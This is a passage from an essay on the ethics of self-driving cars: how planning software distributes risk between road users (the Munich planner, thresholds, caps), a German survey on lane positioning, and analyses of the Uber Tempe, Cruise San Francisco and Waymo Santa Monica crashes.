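The charge becomes more serious as the alternative improves. Suppose a fleet that always brakes kills ten people a year. New software that swerves only when the result is highly certain would save six of them but kill two people who would otherwise have been safe, reducing the total to six deaths. If the company refuses the software, the six people it would have saved die each year, though the cars could have missed them. Davnall's and Hölzer's arguments would no longer apply, because they depend on swerving being more dangerous. Only an argument like Lawlor's, that nobody may pass the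 danger on to the other two, would still count against the software.

Defenders of braking can reply that the car does everything it can for the person in front of it except pass her danger to someone else. Braking lowers her risk, and the car would do the same for a fallen tree. The software never has to compare her with anyone. By contrast, a car that swerves towards one person to save five goes towards him because there are fewer people where he is. Braking also adds no risk for people at the roadside, though it does for anyone following too closely.

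This is a good answer to the charge of targeting, but a rule can determine who will be harmed without comparing people or aiming at them. Engineers have an excuse for now, because they can seldom give the car a reliable alternative to braking. Choosing between braking and an unpredictable swerve is mostly a choice between a smaller risk and a larger one. But if the car can reliably predict that swerving would miss five people and hit one, always braking makes the five the victims. That may still be the right rule, but its defenders would need a moral reason for it and could no longer say that it avoids choosing who is harmed.

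A braking rule also spreads the danger unevenly, since villagers without a pavement and cyclists without a cycle lane can't keep out of the way as Lawlor's careful pedestrian can. Designers can reduce this unfairness by making the car drive more slowly near such people. If someone steps out 8 metres ahead and the car brakes at once at the rate used above, a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour stops in time, while one travelling at 50 still hits her at about 29.

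## Software that distributes risk between road users

Even when no one needs to brake hard, a car that slows down near cyclists makes them safer but delays its passenger by a few seconds. Some engineers want driving software to weigh such effects explicitly by estimating how much danger each possible path creates for each person nearby. The software would then treat a crash as an extreme case of ordinary driving and calculate its response with the same formula that positions the car in its lane.

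Google patented an early version of this idea. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes the patent's example, in which a car is waiting behind a lorry that hides the traffic light. Moving left would improve the car's view but carries small risks. The software calculates a penalty for each bad event by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, so the penalty is 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, so the penalty is also 1. The figures are only illustrations, but any software of this kind has to put people's lives and the car's convenience on one scale.

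### How the Munich planner chooses a path

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed a planner that treats the distribution of danger as an ethical question. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe four steps, which the software repeats many times during a journey:

1. It generates a large number of candidate paths and calculates every road user's risk on each.
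2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a "maximum acceptable risk".
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. It starts along the cheapest of these paths, then plans again.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the software calculates the probability of a collision from the spread of those predictions. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the masses and speeds of those involved and on the angle and place of impact. The researchers fitted the harm estimate to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists, and left out age and sex. A person's risk changes along a path, so the planner uses the highest value.

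It then combines these figures. If Rᵢ is the risk to person i and n is the number of road users, the cost of a path includes four terms:

- Total risk: the sum of all Rᵢ divided by n.
- Equality: the average difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| between two road users, taken over every pair.
- The worst-off: the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that path, however improbable, raised to a power of at least 1.
- Responsibility: a deduction for people who helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The deduction never cancels a person's risk completely.

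Each term has a weight. When at least one path is valid, the planner also adds penalties for discomfort and lost time. If no path is valid, it scores paths on risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a path planner, unlike a trolley, has no initial setting. Staying in the lane therefore gets no special treatment unless engineers add a preference for it to the formula.

The equality term can make the planner choose a path that endangers another person and helps nobody. Suppose two people are near the car. One path gives the first person a 2 per cent risk and the second none, while another gives both of them 2 per cent. The average risk is 1 on the first path and 2 on the second, but the difference between the two people's risks is 2 on the first path and 0 on the second. With equal weights, and the other terms unchanged, the first path has a cost of 3 and the second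 a cost of 2, so the planner would take the second. To avoid this, engineers would have to give equality less than half the weight of average risk.

According to a later paper from Eindhoven and Ingolstadt, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose one another and that Geisslinger and colleagues had taken some out of context. Conflict between principles is normal in ethics, and the planner's weights are meant to settle it. But the weights need to be justified, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to a future social consensus.

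### Tests in simulated traffic

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which didn't account for risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared the hundred highest risks for the car, for all other road users, and for pedestrians and cyclists in particular.

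The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but it exposed others to much less. The risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the risk to the car rose, although they still faced greater danger because a collision hurts them more. The simulated crashes gave weaker support for the ethical planner, because the total harm to people outside the car was about the same with both planners. The researchers attributed this partly to inaccuracies in their risk model and partly to the small number of crashes.

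The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so the researchers didn't test the responsibility term. They gave the other principles equal weight as an example. TUM (2023) announced plans to try the software, which had so far run only in simulations, on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

In February 2026, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues criticised the Munich planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* for estimating risk only from the car's own perspective. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may predict with high confidence that they won't collide, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there. A collision can also hurt one side much more than the other.

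Their planner therefore estimates two risks for every road user it detects, one to its own car and one to the other party. An "egoistic" setting minimises only the first, and an "altruistic" setting only the second. A "collective" setting minimises the average of the two, which is essentially the same as minimising their total, and includes no term for equality or for the worst-off. All three settings also take into account how well the car keeps to its intended route and speed.

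The researchers used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two, varying how certain other drivers were about what the car would do. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited.

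Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk score of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic setting performed worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger without making others consistently safer. These percentages are changes in a calculated score, not in the number of deaths. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models that predict it are still at an early stage. As in the Munich tests, the other road users did not respond to what the car did.

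Even so, the results make it harder to regard a car that protects only its occupants as neutral. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* gives a more dramatic example, in which a bus with 31 people aboard, including the driver, has swerved into a driverless car's lane on a cliff road. If the car continues, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the bus driver will swerve back, lose control and go over the edge. If the car steers into the rock wall, its single occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly continue safely. Continuing would therefore lead to about 28 expected deaths, compared with fewer than one for steering into the wall. The chapter adds that driverless cars will probably belong to wealthier people at first, so always protecting their occupants would shift risk onto poorer road users.

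### Multiplying the risks by twenty

Suppose a car can take one of two paths. Path A gives a cyclist a 5 per cent chance of death, and path B gives each of two pedestrians a 2 per cent chance. The table shows how three rules rank the paths with these probabilities and with every probability multiplied by 20. Lower figures are better in the last three rows.

| | Path A | Path B | Path A × 20 | Path B × 20 |
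|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 5% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Each pedestrian's risk | 0 | 2% | 0 | 40% |
| Total risk | 5% | 4% | 100% | 80% |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 5% | 2% | 100% | 40% |
| Average difference between two people | 3.3% | 1.3% | 66.7% | 26.7% |

All three rules favour path B in both versions. The ranking can't change between versions, because multiplying every risk by the same number multiplies each rule's result by that number. (The Munich planner's term for the worst-off scores both paths the same, because it ignores probability and the greatest possible harm on each path is death.)

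In the first version, a cyclist on path A would survive 19 times out of 20, while in the second the car would certainly kill her. If imposing a risk becomes killing at some probability between these two, the formula includes no threshold for it. Dividing the original figures by 10,000 lowers the cyclist's risk to 5 in a million, perhaps no more than she faces when a car passes a little too close, but the formula still ranks the paths in the same way.

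The size of the risks does matter once the planner includes comfort and time. Suppose each percentage point of total risk adds 1 point to a path's penalty, and path B gets 2 more points for being slower. Path A then has a penalty of 5 and path B has 6, so the car endangers the cyclist to save time. Multiplying the risks by 20 changes the penalties to 100 and 82, and the car takes the slower path. This sensibly stops convenience from outweighing serious danger, but it doesn't separate one kind of danger from another.

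*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* denies that there is a fundamental distinction between certain outcomes, as in trolley cases, and merely probable ones. On that view, a certain death is twenty times as bad as a 5 per cent risk of one, and the formula doesn't need to treat certain deaths separately. But a 5 per cent risk still leaves the cyclist with a good chance of benefiting from the rule that exposed her to it, which a certain death would take away. Anyone who thinks this difference changes what the car may do to her has to add something to the formula.

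### Bending the formula

Goodall proposes that the weight the formula gives to a life should rise exponentially as death becomes more likely, rather than in direct proportion. He reasons that although the US transport department values preventing one death at $9.4 million when it compares safety improvements, nobody is entitled to kill a person by paying that amount, and people don't consult such a figure when they decide whether to rescue trapped miners.

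His proposal makes a difference if path B has a third pedestrian. The total risk is then 5 per cent on path A and 6 per cent on path B, so a planner that minimises the total endangers the cyclist. If every risk is 20 times larger, the totals are 100 and 120 per cent, and the same planner kills her. Suppose engineers instead replace each person's risk p with e⁵ᵖ − 1. With the small risks, path A scores about 0.28 and path B about 0.32, so the car still endangers the cyclist. With the large risks, the scores are about 147 and 19, so the car turns towards the pedestrians, although this raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.2.

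The switch happens when the cyclist's risk passes about 11 per cent. That figure depends entirely on the 5 in the exponent, and a steeper curve would lower it. Engineers can make the formula treat near-certain death differently, but they have to decide how differently before choosing the curve.

### Thresholds and caps

A threshold is easier to explain to the public. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) proposes a system in which designers rank the car's rules by importance and set a risk threshold for each. If ρ is the risk of breaking a rule on some path and γ is the threshold, the path scores max(ρ − γ, 0) on that rule. All paths with risk below the threshold score zero, so the car uses less important rules to choose between them.

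With a threshold of 10 per cent for any one person, paths A and B would both score zero at first, and the car could choose the smoother one. After multiplication by 20 they would score 90 and 30, and the car would take path B.

The designer also chooses how to measure ρ. It can be the average outcome, the worst possible one or the average of some fraction of the worst outcomes. If the rule counts deaths, path B in the example with two pedestrians has the better average outcome, but path A has the better worst case because at most one person can die. Wongpiromsarn proves that the system never produces circular preferences and argues that it makes the car's choices easier to explain, but this consistency doesn't establish which measure or threshold is right.

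The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk works as a cap. In the researchers' example, the car must stay behind a cyclist because overtaking would be too dangerous. They don't set the cap at zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. If every path exceeds the cap, the planner takes the one with the lowest risk cost. With a cap of 10 per cent, both multiplied paths would be over the limit, and the car would choose between them as if there were no cap. The cap is therefore most useful before a crash becomes unavoidable, and it doesn't determine whom the car may hit when it must hit someone.

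A stricter cap with no exceptions would sometimes be impossible to meet, because every available path would expose someone to a large risk. It could also be met perversely, by choosing a victim at random. Suppose a car is certain to kill one of five people and can steer at any of them. If it steers at one, her risk is 100 per cent. If it first draws a number at random, each person's risk before the draw is only 20 per cent, which would satisfy a cap of 25 per cent even though one of them is still certain to die. The planner calculates the risks again a moment later, when the draw has settled who will be hit, so engineers would also have to specify at which moment the cap applies.

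Small risks also accumulate. If a cap allows each car to impose a one-in-a-million chance of death on a cyclist, and she meets 20,000 such cars a year, her yearly risk could reach 2 per cent without any car exceeding the cap. A cap on her total exposure would protect her better, but cars would have to identify and track her. Manufacturers could instead estimate the yearly risk for groups such as regular cyclists at design time, but this would miss a cyclist whose route is unusually dangerous.

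I doubt that any of these numbers marks the point at which risk becomes killing.

A cap on risk makes more sense as a limit on how much danger one person must bear for the benefit of others. Such a cap can be stricter for a pedestrian who gains nothing from the car than for its passenger. It can also apply well below the level of risk at which death is likely, as pollution limits do.

### The designer's ignorance

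The line between imposing risk and choosing victims could also depend on whether designers know who will be harmed. The German ethics commission argued that nobody knows the victims at design time. But developers of a risk-based planner test its weights in thousands of scenarios, and the Munich simulations showed which kinds of road user would bear more danger. A company that ran the same tests for the streets where it operates could learn that one setting was worse for cyclists at a particular roundabout. It still wouldn't know the cyclists' names, but it would know much more than a legislator who approves vaccination without any idea of who will react badly.

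### What better sensors would change

Better sensors would push the car's estimates towards 0 or 100 per cent. In 10,000 encounters like the original one, with two pedestrians, a car that always takes path B would kill about 400 pedestrians, assuming each person's outcome is independent of the others'.

If a car could predict exactly what would happen on each of two paths, it could take a safe one whenever there was one. Someone would die only when both paths were deadly, about 20 times in 10,000. Deaths would fall by 95 per cent, but in every remaining case the software would have identified the victim in advance.

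If anything below a 50 per cent chance of death counts as a risk and anything above it as a killing, the first car imposed risks that led to 400 deaths, while the second killed 20 people. Nobody should prefer the first car for that reason. This threshold makes the moral description depend on how uncertain the car's predictions are, and it rewards manufacturers for using cheap sensors.

The rules for combining risks would also be less useful. In nearly all of the 20 cases, the car would have to choose between killing one cyclist and killing one pedestrian. Both choices would have the same total of one death, the same outcome for the worst-off person, and the same inequality of risk. A cap on risk wouldn't help because both paths would exceed it. Wongpiromsarn's system would no longer need a measure of risk, since a designer who knows how everyone will behave can compare the outcomes directly.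 Each path would have one known outcome, as in a trolley case, so its average and worst case would be the same.

The designers would remain ignorant for longer, because an engineer who writes the software in March doesn't know whom a perfect sensor will detect in June. But a car that also controlled its surroundings could prevent most of the 20 deaths by slowing down a minute earlier. The remaining deaths would result mainly from choices about speed and convenience that the designers could have made differently.

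If a system could predict a whole year of traffic under every possible setting, a company that expected ten deaths a year could identify the victims under each setting before releasing the software. Choosing a setting would then mean choosing who would die. Since each person's survival or death under a given setting would already be certain, judging the settings ex ante would give the same answer as judging them ex post.

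Real cars are still far from this, and some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. Wongpiromsarn notes that a pedestrian is more likely to step out when a car slows near a crossing, so people's behavior depends partly on the car's. Hölzer warns against assuming that a car that drives itself well in one environment will do so in others, and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair overestimate what connections between cars can achieve.

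### Positioning a car between two others

Most risks that driverless cars distribute are tiny and arise when nobody is about to crash. Goodall describes another Google patent, in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, this would transfer some danger from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, who haven't consented to it. Braking wouldn't avoid the choice, because the car has to drive somewhere in its lane.

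Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Germany where a self-driving car should drive when it is between two other road users. In an online survey in December 2021, each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations and could move the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one road user made a collision with that user more likely, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. That chance was always very small, but a collision would kill everyone involved.

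The two researchers varied how many people were in the cars on either side, and sometimes replaced the car on the right with a cyclist. The yellow car was empty in some situations, and in others participants imagined themselves inside it. The final sample of 1,807 people matched the population by age, sex and federal state. However, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 4,104 people began and that more than half failed at least one of two questions about the situation. The answers therefore come from people who understood the task, and those people may differ from the rest of the public.

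With one person on each side, participants put the empty car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, on average they moved it towards the car with fewer people. According to the fitted trend, increasing the number of people on one side from one to five, with one person on the other, shifted the empty car by about nine of the 99 steps. When participants imagined themselves inside, the shift was between six and seven steps, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. Those who imagined themselves inside accepted a slightly higher risk of dying to reduce the chance of a crash that would kill more people.

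To check that participants understood this, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back. They asked 51 people to put the car where their own risk as a passenger was lowest, and the average answer was the middle. Another 57 people chose between two pictures, and 50 of them picked the correct one.

The cyclist made less difference. With one cyclist on the right and one person in the car on the left, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the result was only marginally significant. As the number of people on the left grew, participants moved the car towards the cyclist too. Every collision was fatal, so the cyclist's greater fragility couldn't explain any extra room.

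Bonnefon and colleagues had found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passenger but were reluctant to buy one. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, just as someone may enter a burning building to save a child if there is a fair chance of getting out. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) also found that the perceived risk of injury affected whether people programmed their car to save five pedestrians or its driver, though most saved the pedestrians. But moving a slider had no real consequences for participants, and Krügel and Uhl recommend repeating their experiment with money at stake.

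An invented example shows the trade-off participants were making. Suppose an empty car drives between a car with five people and a car with one. If it stays in the middle, it has a one in a million chance of hitting each. If it moves towards the single driver, the chance of hitting the five halves and the chance of hitting him doubles. Over ten million such journeys, the number of collisions rises from 20 to 25, but the number of deaths falls from 60 to 45. The single driver's risk on each journey doubles to two in a million. No journey involves a dilemma, and on almost all of them nobody is hurt, but the car's position in the lane determines who bears more of the danger. Moving towards the single driver also fails the German commission's condition that a program should lower everyone's risk in equal measure.

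Krügel and Uhl suggest that manufacturers could train cars on the judgments of a representative sample or on the results of a popular vote. They argue that such judgments may have moral force because people make them before any particular traffic situation arises, when their immediate interests don't distort their principles. However, their participants imagined being either passengers in the yellow car or observers, never the single driver on the side to which the car moved.

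## Real crashes in which a preset response decided the outcome

A self-driving car's planning software can only distribute risk among people the car has recognised. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had tracked her for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. It was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

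### Five seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, not moving | None |
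| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Vehicle or unknown object, by turns | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | One-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

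(The car lost a little speed before the alarm because it was approaching a planned right turn.)

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian, even though Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

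The engineers had defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car held off braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. No alarm sounded to alert her when the second began. If the danger remained and braking within those limits would prevent the collision, the car braked up to them. If it would not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

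The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

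A rough calculation suggests that Uber's limits on braking contributed to the severity of the crash, along with the one-second wait. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once, within those limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles an hour, because the braking would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 miles an hour.

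Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

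### What a false alarm costs

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. A driver following too closely may then hit it from behind. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these to false alarms. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), Cruise, another self-driving car developer, recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because it could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

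Suppose, as an invented example, that the software detects 10,000 emergencies, of which only ten are real. If the car brakes at once, about one false alarm in 1,000 injures someone in a following vehicle, so about ten people are hurt. Waiting a second prevents those injuries, but if nobody intervenes, someone dies in half of the real emergencies, for a total of five deaths. If the operator takes over in time in nine out of ten real emergencies, expected deaths fall to 0.5. Waiting may then be defensible, but only because the operator is watching the road.

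Uber therefore needed to know how attentive its operators were. It had cameras pointing at them but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. In the autumn of 2017 it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

The rule against braking just to soften a collision is harder to defend. By the end of the wait, the software had checked the hazard and still predicted a collision, so a false alarm was less likely. The NTSB accepted that a short wait might be reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for combining it with this rule. Uber dropped both after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

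Like the ambulance that is programmed not to brake, Uber's car had instructions that ruled out hard braking when it finally detected someone in its path, whom it classified as a bicycle. But the ambulance keeps going for the sake of its patients, while Uber's rule protected hardly anyone once a collision was unavoidable.

Uber imposed a risk, but nobody there selected Herzberg as the victim. The wait moved some danger from people behind the car to people in front of it, and people who crossed away from crosswalks bore more of that danger because the software predicted their movements badly. Negligence seems the best description of how Uber imposed this risk, though the NTSB doesn't assign blame. The company knew that pedestrians jaywalked and that operators used their phones, and it had disabled a working safeguard without fully replacing it.

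### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise car. It ran over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) pieces together a timeline from their reports.

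The woman stepped into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal about two seconds after the traffic lights turned green. She was in the Cruise car's lane for 2.6 seconds. In that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise take care. The woman then stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic, and a Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour. The Cruise car's software had already predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't take a possible collision into account.

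She entered the Cruise car's lane about 21 feet in front of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked at that moment. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". By Koopman's account, the car had slowed by only half a mile an hour before the impact and braked hard only afterwards.

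The Cruise robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting a pedestrian and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise had programmed it to pull over after a side collision, and its software had misread the crash as one. Remote staff connected only when it was already moving again. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before wheel slip made it slow down and stop. Without that slip, it might have gone on for 100 feet.

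Pulling over is meant to bring a car to a "minimal risk condition", engineers' term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. The German commission also wanted cars to reach a safe condition on their own in an emergency. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape because a car left in the road can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with San Francisco by getting in the way of emergency crews.

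It is hard to decide what a car should do when it doesn't know what it has hit. Cruise's car moved off because it had detected no reason to stay, although the woman was where its sensors had poor coverage. Waiting for a remote employee to look at the video might have blocked the lane for a minute, which matters little when someone may be under the wheels. Koopman thinks the car should have needed a remote employee's approval before moving, and Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

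Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, according to NHTSA. Any of them could have dragged a person trapped underneath if it had misread a crash in a similar way.

The woman survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver, who fled, bears much of the responsibility for the first of them. The dragging is best described as negligence by Cruise, because it is easy to foresee that someone a car has just hit may be underneath it. The manoeuvre was meant to prevent harm and did not involve choosing between her and anyone else.

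It is less clear what Cruise's engineers had considered when they designed the manoeuvre. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, leaves the assessment of the cars' safety to others. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day, but the company's representatives didn't mention it at the first meetings with its regulators. They played or tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. General Motors closed the company in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

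### A child and a modelled driver

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

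Waymo defended the car's response five days later in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. If these figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the energy at impact that it would have had at 14.

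The NTSB's account confirms that the car approached at 17 miles an hour and, from video, that it braked. It gives no speed at impact and doesn't discuss the modelled driver. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed, but peer review of the model doesn't check the measurements fed into it for this crash. As of March 2026, no outside body had published a check of the impact speeds of 6 miles an hour for the car and 14 for the modelled driver. The investigation, to which Waymo is a party, had not yet determined a cause.

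Even if both figures are correct, they may measure too little. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model tests how a driver reacts once a child is visible and ignores whether the driver should already have slowed down. NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman also told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

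Waymo's numbers support his point. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph in the same distance (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. If the car had still been travelling at 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, and had braked just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her.

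The car's approach speed, which Waymo had settled in advance through its design and training, therefore probably determined whether it hit her. Driving more slowly past every queue of parked cars would delay passengers and other traffic, so the company had to accept some risk to people its cars couldn't detect. On the present evidence, Waymo's choice is best described as imposing a risk. Whether it was also negligent depends on how slowly a careful driver would have passed a school at drop-off time. The car's quick braking reduced the danger to the girl and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't shift it to someone else.

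In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model of a careful, competent human driver, developed with TU Delft, a Dutch university. Waymo says engineers could extend it beyond collision avoidance to cover how drivers adapt their behaviour. An extended model might show how fast a careful driver would have approached the queue, but outsiders would still need the crash data to check the comparison.

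### How often cars choose between people

The published evidence did not show a car choosing between one person and another in any of these crashes. That is only weak support for those who doubt that such dilemmas occur. Even if half of all serious crashes involved a choice between people, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that three picked at random included no such choice. These three are also far from a random sample. Two became famous because something went badly wrong with the car's response, and the third is included because the operator publicly defended the response.

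A whole fleet's record would be a better sample. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 171 million miles without a human driver. The company says they had 544 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the reduction at 82 per cent, which implies that its cars had about 120 such crashes. If a car faced a choice between people once every 100 million miles, the fleet should have faced one or two by then. At that rate, a fleet driving a trillion miles a year would face about 10,000 a year. But crash totals don't show whether the car could have hit someone else instead, and they leave out cases in which it chose between two people and then narrowly missed both.

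Investigators could look for such choices in the paths a planner evaluated and rejected. In Tempe, the software had a plan to steer to the right of Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The NTSB mentions nobody else in danger. But if a cyclist had been riding in the lane at the edge of the road, the same plan would have shifted some of the danger to him, and crash statistics would have included him only if the car hit him.
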